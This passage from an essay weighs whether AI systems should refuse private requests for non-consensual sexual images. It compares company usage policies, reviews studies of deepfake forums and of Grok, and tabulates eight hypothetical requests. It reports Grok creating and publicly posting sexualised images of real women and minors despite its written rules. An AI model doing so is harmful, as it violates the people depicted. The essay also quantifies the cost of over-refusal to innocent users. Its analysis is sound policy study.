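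*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question by examining a 4chan deepfake thread. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, mentions of tools and guides on the thread rose briefly in July and August, which suggests that some users went elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues found that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to another site, Hugging Face. But of the 17,702 posts on the thread that asked someone else to make an image, only 62, or about 0.4%, got one in reply. Some of the other posters presumably found what they wanted elsewhere. Still, people who could easily make the images themselves wouldn't need to ask strangers, so even among enthusiasts, many who wanted fakes couldn't readily make them.

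That barrier is getting lower. Renée DiResta, who hosts the Lawfare podcast, points out that AI coding assistants can now explain how to set up an open-weight model at home. But small obstacles can still matter. Kamachee and colleagues cite a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find the pirated material. Company rules can also help people who want to behave decently. The moderators Redmiles's team interviewed used their host's terms of service to justify refusing non-consensual requests.

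The evidence suggests that a refusal by a popular system will stop some casual users but few committed ones. None of these studies measured pictures that people keep to themselves, so the 40% in the earlier example remains a guess. If the true figure were zero, a harm theorist would have no reason to want refusals. Someone concerned with complicity would still want them, because an artist who paints the colleague naked isn't excused by the fact that another studio would do it too.

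### Deciding without knowing which account is right

A company can't wait for philosophers to agree about Öhman's case. One way to proceed is to weigh each possible wrong by how likely it is to be one. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 30% chance that making a private sexual image seriously wrongs the person in it. Let refusing the user cost 1 unit, and let the wrong, if there is one, be 20 times as bad. Complying then has an expected moral cost of:

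0.3 × 20 = 6

That is well above 1, so the system should refuse, even though the decision-maker thinks the user is probably innocent. On these numbers, refusing is better whenever the chance of a serious wrong exceeds 5%. The reasoning is attractive for the holiday photograph because the user loses little. He can ask for a picture of an invented woman instead, while the colleague has no substitute for her own likeness.

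This result depends heavily on the 20, and nobody knows how to compare a wrong on one moral theory with a disappointment on another. Young thinks the complaint against someone who uses a simulation once, deletes it and is never found out may be very weak. If the right figure is 2, the expected cost of complying is 0.6, which is less than the loss of 1 from refusing, so the system should comply. The loss from refusing can also be larger. For the woman writing about her rapist it might be 10, and with the wrong still set at 20, refusing her would make sense only if the chance of a serious wrong were above 50%.

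Used carelessly, the method would also forbid far too much. Many people believe that blasphemy or gay erotica is gravely wrong. A company that gave such a view a 6% chance of being true, and used the same numbers, would have to refuse those requests too. It could reply that gay users would lose much more than 1 unit, and that the number of people who hold a view isn't evidence for it. Both replies are right, but they come from moral judgement, not from the arithmetic. The case for refusing to undress the colleague is stronger because she is a particular person who could complain, and several different accounts give her grounds to do so.

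The calculation also has to include innocent requests that are wrongly blocked. The filter described above blocks about 10.5 of these for every fake it stops. If each refusal causes 1 unit of harm, stopping one fake causes 11.5 units, nearly twice the 6 it is supposed to prevent. If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.1% of innocent requests, the harm would fall to about 2 units. But if 60% of refused users got the picture elsewhere, refusal would prevent only 2.4 units, so even the more accurate filter would prevent only slightly more harm than it caused. A company that relies on this argument therefore needs a filter that rarely blocks innocent requests, such as those for medical diagrams.

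## Company rules, tested on eight requests

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the company behind Grok all forbid users from making a fake nude of a colleague. But they word their bans differently, which matters for less clear-cut requests, such as an erotic story or a cartoon.

### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". This makes consent decisive. The word "content" is broad enough to include an erotic story as well as a picture, though OpenAI doesn't say so. Another rule forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A realistic picture doesn't break this rule if the colleague agreed to it, and a crude cartoon doesn't break it because nobody could mistake the cartoon for a recording. Neither rule makes an exception for private use.

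OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, barred them from producing erotica in text, audio or pictures, except in contexts such as science, news or art. The ban applied whether or not the erotica depicted a real person. OpenAI added that it was exploring ways to allow erotica for adults while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes, so its objection to deepfakes did not depend on the general ban.

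In October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two similar in philosophy and practice. As of September, ChatGPT still restricted erotica and the promised adult mode had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

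The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 bans sexually explicit content of every kind, including erotic chats. The ban therefore covers text as well as pictures, regardless of consent, realism or private use. The policy also bans using Anthropic's products to shame or humiliate people. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its model Claude should act and why. It has few absolute prohibitions, and the only one about sexual material concerns children. Otherwise, Claude is supposed to weigh factors such as how likely and how severe a harm is, whether the people at risk have consented, and how directly Claude would cause it. The constitution also recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to all of them.

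Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI has two relevant bans. The first covers non-consensual intimate imagery, so it applies to pictures and depends on consent. The second covers content, including text, made for pornography or sexual gratification. Keeping a fake nude private doesn't exempt it from the second ban, since private gratification is usually the purpose of making one. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, which might help a satirist or someone writing a memoir.

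Grok now belongs to SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), according to the company's *Terms of Service*. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", altering someone's likeness to put them in an intimate or sexual context, and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". It lists these as violations of a person's privacy or right of publicity, but doesn't mention consent or private use. It is unclear whether a written story depicts someone's "likeness".

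SpaceXSI also forbids depicting people in a defamatory manner or in a "false light". In American law, a statement defames someone only if it reaches a third person, and false light generally requires publicity. If the company uses these terms in their legal sense, a depiction that stays private breaks neither rule.

Civitai, the image-model site, adopted the broadest ban in May 2025, when it prohibited content depicting real people, sexual or not. It had already prohibited sexual content of real people, and it said the payment companies it was negotiating with required the wider ban. There is also a practical case for the ban. Someone can download a model that draws an actress in a ball gown and combine it at home with another that draws nudes, and Civitai has no way of knowing. Unlike a company running a chatbot, a site that distributes models can't base its decisions on what each user makes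 with them.

### Grok in January 2026

The Grok scandal showed that a written rule doesn't always control what a system does. A version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* that predates the scandal banned depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". Bikini images may not count as pornographic, but the policy also prohibited sexualising children, and Grok did that too. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had created and published images of minors in minimal clothing, which were later taken down.

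The scandal came after Grok gained image editing on X in December 2025. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain how this differed from earlier nudification tools. Someone who wanted to humiliate a woman with a fake image used to need a tool, a photograph of her, and somewhere to post the result. On X, her photograph was often already there. A user could publicly reply to it and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread.

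xAI responded in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation and editing through the Grok account on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). By then Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had said "If X cannot control Grok, we will", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

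Both steps concerned the Grok account that posts in public. AI Forensics found that Grok's separate website and app, where users can make pictures without posting them, stayed more permissive. A harm theorist could defend restricting the public account first, since its pictures had an audience as soon as they existed. On the consent and authority views, pictures made in private also wrong the people they depict, so restricting only the public account would leave much of the problem unsolved. SpaceXSI's current policy covers everyone who uses the service and doesn't distinguish between the public account and the website and app.

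### What users still got from Grok

Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after both restrictions. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged possible sexualised images of real people, and a researcher checked each one. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05%, a user explicitly asked for such an image and Grok made it. The share is 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

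The restrictions therefore did not stop Grok from making these images. The study doesn't show whether the restrictions reduced the number of images, because the researchers had no comparable data from before January. It also counts only requests that Grok fulfilled, so it gives no refusal rate.

Few of the requests sound like orders for pornography. About 60% asked for more revealing clothing, 54% for a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit, and 42% for clothes to be removed or more skin to show. Others asked for transparent fabric, a different pose or larger breasts. One user wanted the top two buttons of a shirt undone. Three-quarters of the conversations involved at least two of these types of change, so a filter that looked only for nudity, or judged each instruction separately, would miss many of them. Fontana and colleagues recommend examining the original photograph, the request and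 the result together.

The people depicted looked feminine in 81% of cases. The researchers' model classified 23% as private individuals, but this figure is rough because the model assigned people to the right public role only about half the time. Of the 839 users responsible, 170 made more than one such request, and they accounted for 56% of the conversations. The nine most active users accounted for 20%. Suspending a few accounts might therefore have prevented many images without requiring any judgement about borderline requests from other users.

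Every image in the study was public, so it provides no evidence about images that users make privately with Grok, but it does provide some about filters. The researchers' model flagged 2,643 conversations, of which 1,117 did not qualify. It therefore wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the innocent conversations. The imaginary filter had a lower assumed error rate of 1%, yet it blocked about ten innocent requests for every fake it stopped. Blocking everything the researchers' model flagged would have stopped only about 0.7 innocent images for each fake, because fakes made up 3% of the images in this sample and only 0.1% of requests in the imaginary example. A strict filter is therefore much easier to justify on a service that people often use to make such fakes.

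Some of the mistakes may be hard to eliminate. When three of the researchers independently judged 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether the picture showed a real person or whether it was intimate. An AI system has to make the same judgements before it can apply any of these rules.

### The eight requests

Suppose a user makes each of the following requests and promises to keep the result private. Nobody has asked the person depicted for permission, except for the user's own picture and perhaps the partner's. The harm column is based on ordinary risks of discovery and leaks, without the guarantees in Öhman's case. The last two columns give the most natural reading of each company's current usage policy.

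| Request | Harm | Consent | Authority | Dignity | OpenAI | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude of a colleague | Wrong: it may get out | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Banned | Banned |
| Realistic nude of a film star | Wrong, perhaps less so | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Banned | Banned |
| Erotic story about a living politician | Probably not wrong | Unclear for text | Unclear for text | Depends on the story | Possibly banned | Unclear |
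| Erotic story about a former partner | Wrong if it reveals private facts | Unclear for text | Unclear for text | Depends on the story | Possibly banned | Unclear |
| Nude of the user | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not banned as non-consensual | Banned as worded |
| Nude of a partner said to agree | Depends on whether it's true | Depends on whether it's true | Depends on whether it's true | Probably not wrong if true | Depends on whether it's true | Banned as worded |
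| Realistic video humiliating a manager | Wrong: it may get out | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Probably banned | Unclear |
| Crude nude cartoon of a head of government | Not wrong | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not wrong | Unclear | Probably banned |

The four accounts and the companies agree about the colleague and the film star. The only real difference is that, on the harm account, the objection is weaker for the film star. If thousands of fakes of her are already circulating, one more on somebody's laptop adds little to the damage, whereas a leaked fake of the colleague might be the first her workmates had seen. None of the companies relaxes its rule for this reason, which would mean protecting the film star less because so many people had already mistreated her.

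### The user's own picture and the partner's

When a user asks for a nude picture of themselves, none of the accounts gives anyone grounds to complain. The user agrees to it, has authority over their own likeness, and bears most of the risk of a leak. But the user is a real person, so SpaceXSI's ban on undressing real persons appears to cover the request. The ban could also be read as allowing the request, because it appears in a list of ways to violate a person's privacy, and people don't violate their own privacy by undressing photographs of themselves.

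A company could still defend refusing on the ground that it can't tell who is asking. A man who uploads a woman's photograph can write "this is me", and Fontana and colleagues could not verify the 57 users who claimed to be in their pictures. But this defence is about evidence. If the user could prove who they were with a camera check, and the company still refused, none of the four accounts would support the refusal. (It might have other reasons, such as not wanting to be in the business of nude pictures at all.)

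Whether a system should make the partner's picture depends on whether the partner has really agreed. OpenAI's rule is right in principle, since it forbids only intimate content that is non-consensual, but the system has only the user's word that the partner consented. The 2025 Model Spec told models to assume that users had permission to supply the material they wanted translated or edited, which is sensible for a company report. If a system made the same assumption about a partner's holiday photograph, the ban on non-consensual images would stop only users who admitted they hadn't asked. In the European Union, the user's word alone would presumably not satisfy the ban on systems that make such images.

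SpaceXSI's ban avoids this problem because it applies regardless of consent, but it also blocks requests from couples who are telling the truth. OpenAI has also used a broader consent rule. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit any picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this would have stopped someone from putting a friend in a silly hat without asking, so it resembled Kirkpatrick's authority view more than Benn's view of sexual images.

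### The two stories

The accounts help least with text, because it is unclear whether Benn's argument or Kirkpatrick's right extends to stories. Anthropic doesn't have to answer this question because it bans explicit material, as OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec did. Under either rule, a system should ordinarily refuse to write an explicit story about a politician because it is explicit, regardless of the politician's consent, and should refuse one about two invented people on a train for the same reason.

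A ban this broad protects the politician only incidentally, and none of the four accounts supports applying it to invented characters. A company may have other reasons for the ban, such as keeping explicit material away from children. If OpenAI introduces its adult mode, those reasons will be weaker, and the company will have to decide whether "non-consensual intimate content" includes fiction about real people.

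There are good reasons to treat the politician and the former partner differently. Few people would take an explicit story about a prime minister for a report of real events, and fiction that mocks the powerful has some value even when it is crude. A story about a former partner may contain true details, such as what the two did together or what the partner confided. If the story leaks, people who know them both may believe all of it. Typing those details into a chatbot also reveals them to the company, so the former partner loses some privacy before the system responds.

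But a memoir needs these details too, and a system that refused every sexual passage about an identifiable private person would not help a woman write about her rapist.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec partly solved this by letting models translate, summarise or correct explicit text that a user supplied, provided they added no new explicit material. A model could therefore have edited the woman's own chapter, but would have refused someone who asked for a new sex scene with a former partner. The distinction is reasonable because an editor contributes much less than an author. But it gives less help to people who can't write the first draft themselves, who are often the ones who most need an AI system.

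If the user asks the chatbot to *play* the former partner in an erotic conversation, Young's right not to be simulated gives a further reason to refuse. Neither OpenAI's nor SpaceXSI's usage policy specifically mentions such role-play. OpenAI forbids impersonation as a form of deception, and SpaceXSI forbids impersonating a real person "deceptively", but the user knows that the former partner isn't there.

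### The manager and the head of government

The video of the manager crawling across the office floor contains nothing sexual, so the bans on intimate content don't apply. OpenAI's likeness rule probably does, because the manager has not consented and anyone who came across the video might think it was real. The word "could" in that rule matters because the only person meant to see the video knows it is fake.

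Suppose the employee asks for a "made with AI" caption across every frame. Nobody would then mistake the video for a recording, so the likeness rule no longer seems to apply. A harm theorist should find this reassuring, since a leak would do the manager less damage, though she might still be humiliated or frightened. The caption changes very little on the dignity account, because the employee enjoys her humiliation just as much. Kirkpatrick would also still object, since the wrong lies in generating the performance, not in deceiving anyone. OpenAI's rule on non-sexual likenesses therefore fits the harm account best, but under its rule on intimate content, the same caption on a fake nude of the colleague would make no difference.

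OpenAI's ban on harassment is less useful against the hidden video. The employee would clearly be harassing his manager if he sent it to her, but it is less clear that he harasses her by watching it alone. Anthropic's ban on humiliating people raises the same question. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec was more permissive about text. By default, models were supposed to avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals, but they could write it if a user explicitly asked and no other rule forbade it. A model could presumably have written the employee a savage sketch about his manager. OpenAI therefore treated non-sexual degradation more leniently in words than in realistic pictures, which makes sense given the risk that people will believe the pictures.

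A crude cartoon of a naked head of government is almost the opposite of the manager's video, because it shows nudity but nobody could mistake it for real. On the consent account, the answer depends on whether all nude depictions need consent or only pornography does, since a cartoon drawn to mock a leader is unlikely to be used as pornography. On the authority account, the answer depends on whether an AI caricature counts as depicting the leader or simulating them. The harm account gives no reason to forbid the cartoon, and the dignity account gives little reason if burning a leader's effigy is a tolerable form of protest.

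SpaceXSI's policy still seems to forbid the cartoon, because it alters a real person's likeness to show them in an intimate context. OpenAI's ban on non-consensual intimate content might cover it too, since a head of government is unlikely to have agreed to it. Both policies would then be stricter than English law and the EU ban, which exclude cartoons. The companies presumably wrote these rules with fake nudes of women in mind, and they can reasonably want simple wording, but that wording also covers political satire that few people would say wrongs anyone.

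One user's request in the Grok study, to put Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume with thigh-high boots, is harder to classify. The researchers counted it as non-consensual intimate imagery, along with requests to undress private women, and identified Trump as a target in 20 conversations. Some of those users were probably mocking a president. A realistic picture of a female leader in the same costume might also be mockery, but it would draw on an old habit of belittling women in politics by sexualising them, as Mahr argues. A company can't easily write a rule that permits one picture and forbids the other.

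Allowing every cartoon would be simple to enforce, but it would let the user with the holiday photograph get a cartoon nude of the colleague. She holds no office, and mocking her serves no public interest. A narrower exception would cover only obviously unreal satire of people who hold or seek political power. It would still permit some sexist cartoons, and a system would sometimes misjudge who counts as a politician. Those mistakes seem less serious than letting AI companies ban everyone from using their tools to draw a ruler naked.
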